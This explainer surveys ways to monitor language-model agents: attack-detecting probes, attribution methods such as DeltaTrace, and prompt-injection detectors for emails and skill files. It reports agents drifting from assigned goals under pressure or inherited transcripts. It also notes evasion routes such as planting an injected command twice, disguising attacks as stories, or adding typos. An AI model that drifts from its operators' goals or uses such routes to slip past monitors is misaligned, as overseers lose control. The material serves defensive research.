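Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long ones, often inside large amounts of code. The table shows how often each method missed an attack or flagged a harmless long prompt. In a multi-turn attack, the harmful purpose emerges gradually. Disguised attacks are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote as part of a story.

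| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe with plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

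Long prompts are a problem even for an attention probe. In the four-token example, adding 1,000 uninformative tokens reduces the third token's weight from 0.87 to 0.02 and the probability from 0.91 to 0.13. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. With the same numbers, the window around the third token still gives 0.81.

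Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long texts, because they contain more windows. One probe that took the maximum over single tokens flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem, but it raised the training cost 22-fold. Neither approach helped much with disguised attacks.

Hallucination probes also depend on their training data. SAPLMA, for example, was trained on data from HaluEval and scored much lower on TriviaQA. Attention-based detectors can be just as sensitive to it. Volodichev and colleagues fitted several of them on one of HaluBench's six sources and tested them on the other five. The AUROC of a simplified Lookback Lens fell by 0.15 on average, to 0.51, while RAUQ, which needs no labels, and INTRYGUE lost at most 0.01. No method scored above 0.53 on financial filings. The researchers didn't run the same test on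 hidden-state probes, so it is unclear which kind of signal transfers better.

The amount of training data a probe needs depends on the concept. When *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) reduced training sets from 590 examples to 80, the AUROC of probes for harmful or high-stakes conversations fell by a few hundredths, but the AUROC of probes for instructions fell by up to 0.21.

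Small numerical differences between servers matter much less. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across batch sizes and number formats and found that rounding had no harmful effect when the prompt stayed the same. During generation, rounding can occasionally change a token, so the probe then scores a different text.

### What a probe cannot trace

A probe's score doesn't show which earlier text produced the hidden state. Halfway through the model, a token's hidden state may combine information from the user's request, a retrieved document and the model's own previous words, and the probe adds up the state's entries without separating them by origin. If the score indicates that an assistant is about to reveal a password, the cause could be a command hidden in an email or a direct request from the account's owner. These cases need different responses but could produce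 the same score.

The weights of an attention probe show only which positions the probe read, not where the information at those positions came from. In the dictionary tests on Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers had already brought the target of the lookup to the last prompt token. A probe could put all its weight on that token and predict the target correctly, but its weights would not show which part of the prompt named the target. Sparse features have the same limitation. A feature for wrong years may reveal the type of error, but not whether the year came from a retrieved document or from the model's training.

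## How can the influence of earlier tokens be measured without attention?

An operator can measure the influence of an earlier passage by masking it and checking how far the probability of the same response falls. This works for any architecture because it needs only output probabilities. More elaborate attribution methods divide the change among individual tokens. Attention weights never measured influence directly, so the lack of an attention map matters less here.

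### Did attention weights measure influence?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested the common assumption that the words with the most attention are responsible for a model's output. They reasoned that if this were true, attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and moving the weights to other words should change the output. Most of their models had a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network.

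Neither expectation held consistently. On film reviews, the attention weights had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each word would affect the output, and about 0.30 with the effect of removing each word. In one negative review, the weights were concentrated on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights, concentrated on "was", that left the model's output unchanged at 0.01.

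They suspect that the recurrent network caused the mismatch, because it had already mixed information from the whole text into each position. With an encoder that handled each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. The attention layers of a hybrid model similarly receive input that recurrent layers have already mixed across positions.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, whereas training fits a model's attention and its other parameters to each other. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first false.

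Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make the same predictions with different attention. They succeeded, although they could not change the attention as much as the earlier experiment had. They then used each set of weights to guide a simple classifier that saw one word at a time. On film reviews, the original weights gave an F1 of 0.905, equal weights 0.863 and the substitutes 0.700. The original weights had therefore captured something about which words mattered, though on one of the four datasets the substitutes did just as well. They concluded that attention can offer a plausible explanation of how a model reached its output, but that the substitutes are a reason not to treat it as the one faithful explanation.

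A head's output also depends on the size of the vectors it combines. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured a token's contribution as its attention weight times the length of its transformed value vector. By this measure, a token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. In BERT, an early transformer, the token that separates two passages received large weights but had small vectors, so it contributed little. This fits the idea that a head attends to a sink when it has nothing useful to add, although SinkProbe's sinks tended to have large vectors.

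*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argued that anyone who wants a faithful measure of each word's importance should use a method designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) still did not expect the debate over attention to end soon. More recent work treats attention as useful but incomplete evidence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a linear model that uses attention to predict the effect of removing each source. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested attention rollout, which multiplies attention maps across layers, on vision-language models. Rollout had the best insertion scores on visual puzzles but trailed newer methods on mathematical problems.

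Attention weights can still help detect hallucinations, but they are much weaker evidence that a particular email caused an agent's action.

### Deletion tests

In a deletion test, the operator masks one passage, runs the same response through the model again and compares the log-probabilities:

effect = log p(response | full prompt) − log p(response | prompt without the passage)

With the passage masked, the model scores the original response instead of writing a new one. The response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and the passage's effect is how far masking lowers that sum, in nats. The effect is positive if the passage made the response more likely and negative if it made it less likely. An effect of 0.69 nats means that masking the passage halves the response's probability.

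Redundant passages make this test misleading. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a television series' release date, where the context contains both a real news item with the date and an injected command to output the same date. Suppose the response has a probability of 0.90 with both passages, 0.88 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither.

| Masked text | Probability of the response | Effect in nats |
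|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| Injected command | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| News item | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Both | 0.02 | 3.81 |

If two passages contain the same information, removing either one alone changes the response little. Both then look irrelevant, even though the response depends almost entirely on having at least one of them. An attacker could exploit this by planting the same command twice. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same failure in teams of AI agents. If every agent has an identical copy, removing one agent changes little because its copy does the same work.

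Running the model with only one passage at a time would solve this case but fail in others. If the context says that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie, neither sentence alone shows that Alice is taller than Charlie. A deletion test would detect the influence of both sentences, but deleting either one would remove the whole effect, so their scores would add up to about twice the joint effect.

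Shapley values handle both cases by averaging the effect of adding a passage over every possible order. In the release-date example, whichever passage comes first adds log(0.88 / 0.02) = 3.78 nats, and the second adds 0.02. Each passage therefore gets 1.90 nats, half of the joint effect. Calculating the values exactly requires a run for every subset of passages, or more than a million runs for 20 passages.

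Several methods reduce the number of runs. Wang and colleagues test groups of passages, keep the groups with the highest scores and split them until single passages remain. On a set of real search queries, this found 89% of the malicious texts that one kind of attack had planted. *ContextCite* (2024) masks random subsets of the context and fits a linear model with few nonzero weights to the results. One example used 32 runs for 98 sentences. But a linear model assumes that effects add up, so it can't fully represent redundancy. *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates the effect of deleting one passage at a time, partly by using a proxy model.

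### FlashTrace and long reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering are harder to trace, because the answer depends directly on the reasoning and only indirectly on the source. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, measured this in Qwen3-8B with an older attribution method. As the reasoning grew longer, its share of total attribution rose from about 80% to over 90%, and the share of key source tokens ranked in the top 10% of the input fell from 26% to below 10%.

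Their own method, FlashTrace, still needs attention weights. In each head, it multiplies a source token's transformed value v(j) by all the attention that the token receives from the response:

z(j) = v(j) × Σ a(i, j), for i in the response

The sum is a column sum, so a rescoring kernel like Volodichev and colleagues' could compute it without storing the attention map. FlashTrace then measures how much shorter the summed output y would be without the contribution z. If removing z would make y longer, the score is zero, so FlashTrace can't show that a token opposed the response.

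FlashTrace then traces the reasoning back to earlier tokens by repeating the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighted by their scores from the first round. Suppose the first round gives 10% of the attribution to the source and 90% to the reasoning, and the second round traces 40% of the reasoning back to the source. The source's total is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.46.

FlashTrace took less than 20 seconds on a 5,000-token response, while the fastest earlier method took over 38 minutes. Pan and colleagues say the scores measure how much information a token passes on, not its direct causal effect, and they use deletion tests to check that the two agree.

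*Tokengeist* (2026) applies the same kind of recursion to conversations between agents and users, tracing each intermediate turn back through its own context. On TauBench, a customer-service benchmark, recursion raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. It also raised the share from 39.8% to 76.5% for a retrieval method that reads no model internals, so recursion can help even when a model has no attention maps.

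### Relevance in state-space layers

FlashTrace's formula uses attention weights, which a recurrent layer doesn't have. Implicit attention and LaTIM derive substitutes for these weights, while *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) traces the output backward without them. It uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score into shares called relevance and passes them back layer by layer to the input. Each layer should pass on exactly as much relevance as it receives.

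The simplest version multiplies each input by its gradient. In Mamba, this fails to conserve relevance in three places, so the total relevance of the inputs no longer matches the output. The first is the SiLU function, x × σ(x). An input of 2 gives an output of 1.76, but the input times the gradient is 2.18. MambaLRP treats σ(x) as a constant, here 0.88, which brings the relevance back to 1.76. The second is the recurrence, whose gates MambaLRP also treats as constants. The third is the output gate, where multiplying two signals would double the relevance, so MambaLRP halves the result.

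Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested MambaLRP by removing words in order from most to least relevant, then in the reverse order. A larger gap between the two resulting curves means a better ranking. For a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba that classified film reviews, the gap was 1.16 with MambaLRP and 0.34 with a method based on implicit attention. The rule for the recurrence mattered most. Leaving it out reduced the gap from 1.98 to 0.58 in a separate test on film reviews.

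Some tokens matter because they make the layer forget earlier text. MambaLRP gives them no relevance for that effect because it treats gates as constants. The method also needs access to gradients and has to store the model's intermediate results, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

### How DeltaTrace divides a measured change

*DeltaTrace*, from October 2026, works with both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers and includes the effects of the gates. It begins with a deletion test that masks all the source tokens at once, then divides the measured change among those tokens.

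First, the model scores the same response twice. One run uses the original prompt. The other, the reference run, replaces every source token with an end-of-text token and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The difference in the response's log-probability between the two runs, ΔF, is the total to divide. In the release-date example, it is 3.81 nats.

Next, DeltaTrace works backward from the response to the input. For each operation, it calculates a finite-difference slope from the two runs:

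slope = (original output − reference output) / (original input − reference input)

Suppose each of the two passages adds 1 to some internal signal, and the log-probability of the response is −3.91 when the signal is 0, −0.13 when it is 1 and −0.11 when it is 2. The curve is almost flat at 2, so an ordinary gradient would give both passages almost no credit, just as the deletion test did. The average slope from 0 to 2 is 3.80 / 2 = 1.90, so each passage gets 1.90 nats, the same as its Shapley value.

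In many operations, two inputs change at once. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while the value it multiplies rises from 10 to 20, so their product rises from 2 to 12. DeltaTrace multiplies each change by the mean of the other quantity. This attributes 0.4 × 15 = 6 to the weight and 10 × 0.4 = 4 to the value, which add up to the full change of 10. DeltaTrace uses a separate rule for softmax, because an increase in one weight lowers the others.

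In a Gated DeltaNet layer, the slopes pass from each output back to the query and the recurrent state. From the state, they pass back through the earlier updates to the keys, the values and both gates. DeltaTrace does this calculation twice, swapping the roles of the two runs the second time, and averages the results.

At the input, each source token has an embedding e(i), the vector with which the model first represents it, and a vector of slopes m(i). The token's share of the change is

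A(i) = m(i) · [e(i) − e(mask)]

The shares of all source tokens add up to ΔF. Tokens that supported the response have positive shares, and tokens that opposed it have negative ones. An operator can also add up the shares in a sentence or passage.

DeltaTrace rebuilds the attention weights of both runs one tile at a time, as FlashAttention does, so it never stores a full attention map. It processes Gated DeltaNet layers in chunks of 64 tokens, using states saved at the chunk boundaries. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the length of the text, although computation in the attention layers still grows quadratically.

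### Results on a transformer and a hybrid

The tests used 1,243 examples from 13 tasks that Pan and colleagues released. In the retrieval tasks, the model has to find values hidden among distractors, and in variable tracking, it has to follow a chain of assignments. HotpotQA, MoreHopQA and MATH require reasoning.

Two of the measures, RISE and MAS, are based on deletion. RISE masks the highest-ranked tokens in 20 steps and measures the area under the curve of the response's score, so a lower value means that the ranking placed influential tokens nearer the top. MAS also checks whether the size of the tokens' scores matches the fall in the response's score. Recall, the third measure, is the share of known evidence that appears among the top-ranked tokens.

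On Qwen3-8B, a transformer, DeltaTrace had the best RISE of seven methods on 10 of the 13 tasks and the best MAS on 11. On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace was compared only with FlashTrace, and had the better RISE on nine tasks and the better MAS on 12. The table shows some of the hybrid results.

| Task | Recall, FlashTrace | Recall, DeltaTrace | RISE, FlashTrace | RISE, DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
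| HotpotQA | 58.33% | 95.83% | 0.215 | 0.147 |
| Variable tracking, 10 steps | 81.90% | 94.23% | 0.154 | 0.156 |
| Retrieval, 2 keys | 52.92% | 71.94% | 0.098 | 0.100 |
| Retrieval, 8 keys | 10.72% | 14.63% | 0.370 | 0.403 |
| MATH | not measured | not measured | 0.378 | 0.264 |

In the HotpotQA results, an example counts as a success only if the selected sentences include every supporting fact. These sentences may contain up to 30% of the passage's tokens. DeltaTrace succeeded on 46 of 48 examples and FlashTrace on 28. On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace succeeded on 41 and FlashTrace on 36, while AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers, did best with 42.

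DeltaTrace had a worse RISE score than FlashTrace on all three tasks that asked for several keys, in both models, and on the longest variable-tracking task in the hybrid model. With eight keys, its MAS score was also worse in both models. It still found more of the evidence in these tasks, so which ranking is better can depend on the measure.

The comparison may favour DeltaTrace in two ways. RISE and MAS mask tokens in the same way as DeltaTrace's own reference run, though this doesn't affect recall. FlashTrace's formula uses attention weights, which three quarters of the hybrid's layers don't have, and the paper doesn't explain how it handled those layers. This second problem doesn't apply to Qwen3-8B, where DeltaTrace also did better on most tasks.

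In a timing test on 16 Qwen3-8B examples, DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace, limited to one round of recursion, took 12.16, or about 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per example for each method. Peak memory use was 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. These requirements are reasonable for reviewing flagged cases but less so for live monitoring, because DeltaTrace needs two forward passes and a backward pass on the finished response, and a live monitor would have to repeat them as the response grew.

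Shares that add up to the right total can still be wrong individually. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that certain attribution methods can do no better than guessing at how a model would respond to other changes in its input. The proof covers methods that are both complete, meaning that their shares add up to the total change, and linear, meaning that the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of each model's shares. DeltaTrace is complete by design but may not be linear, so the proof may not apply to it. An operator can check an important result by masking the suspect passage together with any passages that repeat it.

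### How the reference text changes the answer

Every result above depends on what replaces the masked text. Suppose an email says "The meeting has moved to Friday", and an assistant answers "Friday" with a probability of 0.90. Three replacements for the sentence could give very different effects:

| Replacement | Probability of "Friday" | Effect in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Mask tokens | 0.20 | 1.50 |
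| "The meeting has moved to Monday" | 0.01 | 4.50 |
| "The meeting has moved to the end of the week" | 0.60 | 0.41 |

Each of these effects comes from a different comparison, so none is the true one. The mask shows what the sentence added compared with no information. The Monday sentence shows how much the choice of day mattered, and the last replacement shows what the exact day added to a vaguer statement.

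The reference also determines which words can receive credit. With the Monday sentence as the reference, only the embedding of "Friday" differs between the two runs, so DeltaTrace would give that word all 4.50 nats. With mask tokens as the reference, it would divide 1.50 nats among all the words in the sentence, and some shares could be negative.

Replacing a passage with a long row of end-of-text tokens makes the input unlike normal text, so part of the measured change may come from the strange prompt rather than the missing information. Deleting the passage avoids the strange tokens but shifts the position of all later text. Substituting a harmless passage of the same length and format is closer to normal use, but someone has to write or select it.

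When an email may contain a prompt injection, a good reference is the same email with a harmless sentence in place of the suspected command. Comparing the two emails' effects shows what the command contributed, whereas masking the whole email would also include the effect of its legitimate information. A threshold tuned with one kind of reference should not be applied to scores computed with another.

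## Can these signals show that an agent is drifting from its goal?

So far, these signals don't reliably show that an agent is drifting from its goal. Attention to the text that states a goal tends to fall as the transcript grows, even if the agent still follows the goal. The most accurate probe predicts that an agent is about to fail, but an agent can fail without changing its goal. There is stronger evidence for monitors of hijacked agents, but they detect an attacker's text, and an agent can drift without an attacker.

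### What counts as goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025; earlier titled *Technical Report*) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. It measures drift by behaviour alone and makes no claims about the model's internal state.

Suppose an agent manages a fund and has orders to keep the emissions of the companies it owns as low as possible. One day it buys an oil stock. There are several possible reasons:

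| What happened | Why the agent bought the stock |
|---|---|
| Goal drift | Over many rounds of complaints about returns, its choices came to favour profit |
| Plain failure | It was still trying to cut emissions but misread the company's data |
| Forgotten instruction | It no longer had, or no longer retrieved, the text about emissions |
| Hijacking | An email contained a hidden command to buy the stock |

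Researchers categorise drift differently, and the categories can overlap. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) distinguish context drift, the loss or corruption of information in a conversation, from alignment drift, a departure from intended behaviour or values. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses "goal drift" for a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall task. This includes an agent that wastes time searching a topic after finding what it needed, even if it never works against its goal.

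### The case for watching attention

An agent's goal is usually at the start of the transcript, in the system prompt. As the transcript grows, the goal shares attention with more tokens. If an attention head spread its weight evenly, a 100-token goal would receive 10% of the weight after 1,000 tokens and 0.1% after 100,000. A modified fused kernel can add up the weight on the goal's tokens, so a monitor could raise an alarm when the sum gets too low.

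The early evidence comes from chatbots. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model talked to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." In each round, one copy also answered a test question, and a short program scored how well the answer followed that copy's prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama-2-70B-chat gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to adopt its partner's.

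Li and colleagues tracked one attention head's weight on the system prompt in Llama-2-7B. The weight stayed almost level within a reply but dropped sharply between turns. Evenly spread attention would have declined smoothly as the conversation grew, so length alone doesn't explain the pattern. The researchers say this shows only that fading attention and drift occur together.

Split-softmax is a method for reducing drift by raising the model's attention to the prompt. It replaces the prompt's total attention weight π with π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights so that the total is still 1. With k = 0.5, a weight of 0.04 becomes 0.20. For the same loss of accuracy on a general-knowledge test, split-softmax generally kept the model closer to its instructions than two other methods did, although repeating the prompt worked better late in a conversation.

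Extra attention might help at any point in a conversation, so an improvement from boosting attention doesn't prove that fading attention caused the drift. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) compared a constant boost with one of the same average size that grew as the text got longer, to cancel the fading. The growing boost did no better.

Researchers still use attention to the prompt as a warning sign. *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers* (2026) combines it with output entropy and the distance between the current hidden state and that of the last prompt token. Compliance also tends to fall in longer conversations, according to studies that *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews. But two quantities that both change with length will be correlated even if neither affects the other. An attention monitor should therefore have to predict drift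 better than a token count does.

### Does distance from the goal cause drift?

Arike and colleagues tested this with a simulated investment fund. In each simulated quarter, the agent receives new prices and uses tools to buy and sell stocks. One group of stocks suits its assigned goal and the other suits a competing goal. The main drift score is how far the share of the budget going to the first group falls below its level in a run without pressure. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

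The agent faces pressure from news articles and unhappy stakeholders but never receives a direct order to change its goal. In a harder version, it must first pursue profit as a means to an end, then return to cutting emissions once the fund reaches a set size. A second score measures how many of the stocks previously held for profit the agent fails to sell.

All four models drifted more after a longer profit phase, but to very different degrees. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only minimally after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens.

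A longer profit phase puts more text between the agent and its goal, but it also gives the agent more examples of itself seeking profit. To separate these effects, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than with the real history and rose only slightly with length, so token distance explained little of the drift. The one exception was Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell old stocks.

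The experiment didn't measure attention. Repeated filler may draw less attention away from the system prompt than a real trading history does, so the result is stronger evidence against distance as the cause of drift than against fading attention.

In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool results with random strings. Drift scores rose as the number of these replies grew, which suggests that agents copy patterns from their own history. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The score is also hard to interpret here, because an agent that copies the random strings makes no trades and so gets the maximum drift score without having adopted another goal.

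### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models showed no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then gave these models the transcript of a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted and let them take over for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

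Some agents recognized the right goal but didn't fully act on it. After taking over from an agent that had failed to switch goals, most models spent new money correctly but kept the old stocks. A monitor that checked only whether the model still represented the goal could miss this.

Unclear instructions can also look like drift. GPT-5-mini drifted under a weaker prompt, but not when told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held. The setting mattered too, as most models recovered from an inherited transcript much better in a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank patients, than in the trading test.

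The goal reversal test is the most useful experiment for designing a monitor. An agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote its original system prompt to demand low emissions, leaving the rest of the transcript unchanged. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the reasoning version of Sonnet usually succeeded. Since the new goal was in the same place for every model, its position can't explain these differences.

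### Why low attention need not mean a lost goal

Later text can carry information from the goal, so a model may use the goal without attending to its original wording. If an agent writes "Next, sell the coal stocks to cut emissions" in its plan, it can later read the plan instead of the system prompt. A monitor that adds up only the attention weight on the system prompt would count this as lost attention to the goal.

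Xiang measured a similar effect in small transformers. Xiang placed two different prompts before the same text, so any difference between the hidden states on that text had to come from the prompts. In most layers of the trained models, the difference shrank by a factor of roughly 3.5 to 5 for every tenfold increase in length. Some of the difference came from tokens that attended directly to the prompt, and some came indirectly, from tokens that attended to later text that already contained information from the prompt. In most layers of a trained 160-million-parameter model, the indirect route supplied about half of the difference that remained late in the text. This split is rough because the two contributions partly cancelled each other.

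Attention to the system prompt can also be high when little of it goes to the goal. Much of the attention weight in Xiang's trained model went to sinks, such as the first token and prompt delimiters, which carried nothing specific to the prompt. The system prompt usually contains the first token, so a monitor that counts that token may report high attention to the goal when most of the weight is on a sink.

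Generated text can preserve information after it has faded from the hidden states. Once a model has started writing in French, for example, the French text makes it more likely to continue in French. In a small test, Xiang trained a classifier to identify a prompt's language from a few words the model wrote about 512 tokens later. It was right 81% of the time for one model and 84% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. Changes of a single word were no longer detectable.

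Hybrid models can also carry information in their recurrent state. In the dictionary tests on Qwen3.5, this state held the target of the lookup, but the prompts were short, so it remains unclear whether it can preserve a goal over 100,000 tokens.

### RouteGuard and AgentWatcher

*RouteGuard* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looks for poisoned skills. A skill is a file of instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task, so a malicious command doesn't stand out as it might in a web page. Before the agent uses the file, a frozen model reads the trusted instructions, the file and a short test prompt, such as one about whether to use the skill.

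RouteGuard divides the file into chunks and measures how much attention the response tokens put on each one. In every layer, it combines three standardized numbers:

attention score = z(largest chunk weight) + z(lead over the second chunk) − z(entropy over chunks)

A high score means that one chunk dominates. A second score compares hidden states and rises when the response is more similar to a chunk of the file than to the trusted instructions. RouteGuard combines the outputs of two classifiers that use these scores and related features.

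The reported benefit of combining these signals is doubtful. F1 is calculated from precision and recall, but the F1 scores reported for the full detector are much higher than its precision and recall allow. Averaging over several models can't explain this, because the mean F1 can't exceed the F1 calculated from mean precision and recall. The table compares the reported scores with recalculated ones for the Skill-Inject benchmark and two of its subsets.

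| Test | Attention alone | Hidden states alone | Combined, reported | Combined, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Skill-Inject | 0.547 | 0.444 | 0.753 | 0.553 |
| Attacks at different lines | 0.574 | 0.646 | 0.795 | 0.657 |
| Attacks in descriptions or skill lines | 0.764 | 0.756 | 0.883 | 0.762 |

According to the recalculated figures, combining the two signals works hardly better than using the stronger one alone. Hidden states work about as well as attention in one subset and better in the other, but worse on the full benchmark. An operator without attention maps could therefore still use part of RouteGuard, with some loss of accuracy.

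To keep the attention part on a fused stack, a kernel would need to keep a running total for each chunk, much as it can already do for a prompt. A hybrid model would supply these totals only from its attention layers, so the classifier would need retraining. RouteGuard runs before the skill does, so an operator could also use a separate transformer with eager attention.

*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's proposed action. An attribution model, by default Llama-3.1-8B, reads the user's task, the retrieved documents and the action. AgentWatcher averages the action tokens' attention to each document token over all heads and layers. It finds the three ten-token windows with the most attention, adds 150 tokens before and 50 after each, and passes these excerpts to a second language model, which checks them for an injection using a list of written rules.

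On AgentDojo with GPT-4o mini as the agent, this cut the success rate of attacks from 22% to 1% or less, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. Each check took 8.2 seconds on an A100, so Wang and colleagues recommend running it only before risky actions.

The attribution model needs column sums over the action's rows, which a second kernel pass can compute without storing the attention map. AgentWatcher doesn't read the agent's internals, so the agent can be a hybrid or a closed model. But the agent may draw on different parts of the text than the attribution model does.

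Attention may not be essential to AgentWatcher. On AgentDojo, finding the excerpts with log-probabilities or giving the second model the whole context worked about as well as using attention. Attribution helped more on some long texts. In one set of attacks on code completion, 10% succeeded without attribution, compared with 3% with either AgentWatcher's attention method or log-probabilities.

Neither system is designed to detect goal drift. RouteGuard finishes its check before the agent starts using the skill. AgentWatcher searches retrieved documents for injected commands, and its attribution step leaves out the agent's own earlier actions. AgentWatcher could easily miss drift that an agent inherited from a transcript with no malicious commands.

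### Changed goals or coming failure?

*Goal-Drift Probes*, listed for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, describes linear probes on the hidden states of a Qwen2.5-7B agent. The agent played ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere. One probe identified the type of task with 83.4% balanced accuracy, which gives every type equal weight. Another predicted whether the agent would fail three steps in advance, with an AUROC of 0.989.

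The result held up in several checks. Failed runs may last longer than successful ones, so the step number alone could reveal the outcome. But after the researchers removed all linear information about the step number from the hidden states, the AUROC was still at least 0.939 in every layer. It averaged 0.99 on task types left out of training and was 0.97–0.98 when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3-8B.

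On two collections of runs generated with other random seeds, the AUROC dropped from 0.989 to 0.88–0.91. At 0.989, the probe misranks about one in 90 pairs of failed and successful runs, compared with one in ten at 0.90. The lower figure is probably a better guide to how the probe would perform on new runs.

Despite its title, the paper's main result is about failure. Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. An agent that searches the same cupboard until time runs out is still looking for the mug, while one that starts washing plates may have changed its goal, but both runs get the same label because both failed. The probe directions for different kinds of failure were also very similar (cosine similarities of at least 0.79), which the paper interprets as a single "about-to-fail" axis. That is useful for stopping runs that are likely to fail, but it doesn't distinguish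 a changed goal from other causes.

The task probe comes closer to measuring the goal, but it shows only that the hidden state contains information about the task, not that the agent is acting on it.

*From Actions to Understanding* (2026) used probes on Llama-2-7B agents in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Successful and failed runs began to diverge at step 3. An agent has had little time to drift from its goal by then, so such an early warning may reflect a poor plan or a difficult task rather than drift.

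### What a convincing test would contain

A test of goal drift needs runs in which agents act alike but pursue different goals. In the trading simulation, researchers could offer a company with both the lowest emissions and the highest profits, whose stock an agent would buy under either goal. They would have to record the monitor's output at that point, before a later choice between a clean company and a profitable one showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

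The assigned goal should vary independently of the one the agent pursues:

| | Later choices favour low emissions | Later choices favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Told to cut emissions | on goal | drifted |
| Told to maximize profit | drifted | on goal |

A drift monitor has to separate the drifted cells from the other two. Neither a probe that reads only the system prompt nor one that predicts only the next purchase could do this, because the first would give the same answer across each row and the second would give the same answer down each column.

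Researchers could use inherited transcripts and goal reversal to produce the drifted runs. The earlier transcripts would have to differ between drifted and non-drifted runs, because the same model given identical text would have practically identical hidden states. Researchers should match the transcripts in length, style and past purchases, then check that a classifier given only the text can't tell the two groups apart. They should also include agents that still pursue the assigned goal but fail for another reason, such as a broken trading tool.

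Small differences in wording, such as typos, can make prompt injections harder to detect even when the user's intent is unchanged. *Latent Undertow* found that about three ordinary typos per message lowered one probe's detection rate for prompt injections by 12 percentage points, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The other requirement is an intervention on the signal, with a control. Xiang's experiment is a good example. Boosting attention to the prompt reduced the rate at which the prompt's trace faded in layer 11 of a small model from 0.65 to 0.25, where zero means no fading. An equally strong boost to a different passage reduced it only to 0.53. The boosts made the model worse at predicting text, by 16% and 10% respectively, so without the second boost it would have been hard to rule out general disruption as the cause.

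To test whether a drift probe's direction affects behavior, researchers could shift the hidden state along that direction and see whether the agent's later purchases change, then compare the result with an equal shift in a random direction. In a hybrid model, they could copy the recurrent state from a profit-seeking run into a matched run that seeks low emissions and, as a control, repeat the test with the state from another low-emissions run. If only the state from the profit-seeking run made the agent buy the profitable stock, the recurrent state would contain information that affects which goal the agent pursues.

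## How should a monitor be chosen and tested when there is no map?

An operator can choose a monitor by asking, in order, what it must detect, which of the model's layers have attention maps, which internal signals the server exposes, and how long the monitor may take to reach a verdict.

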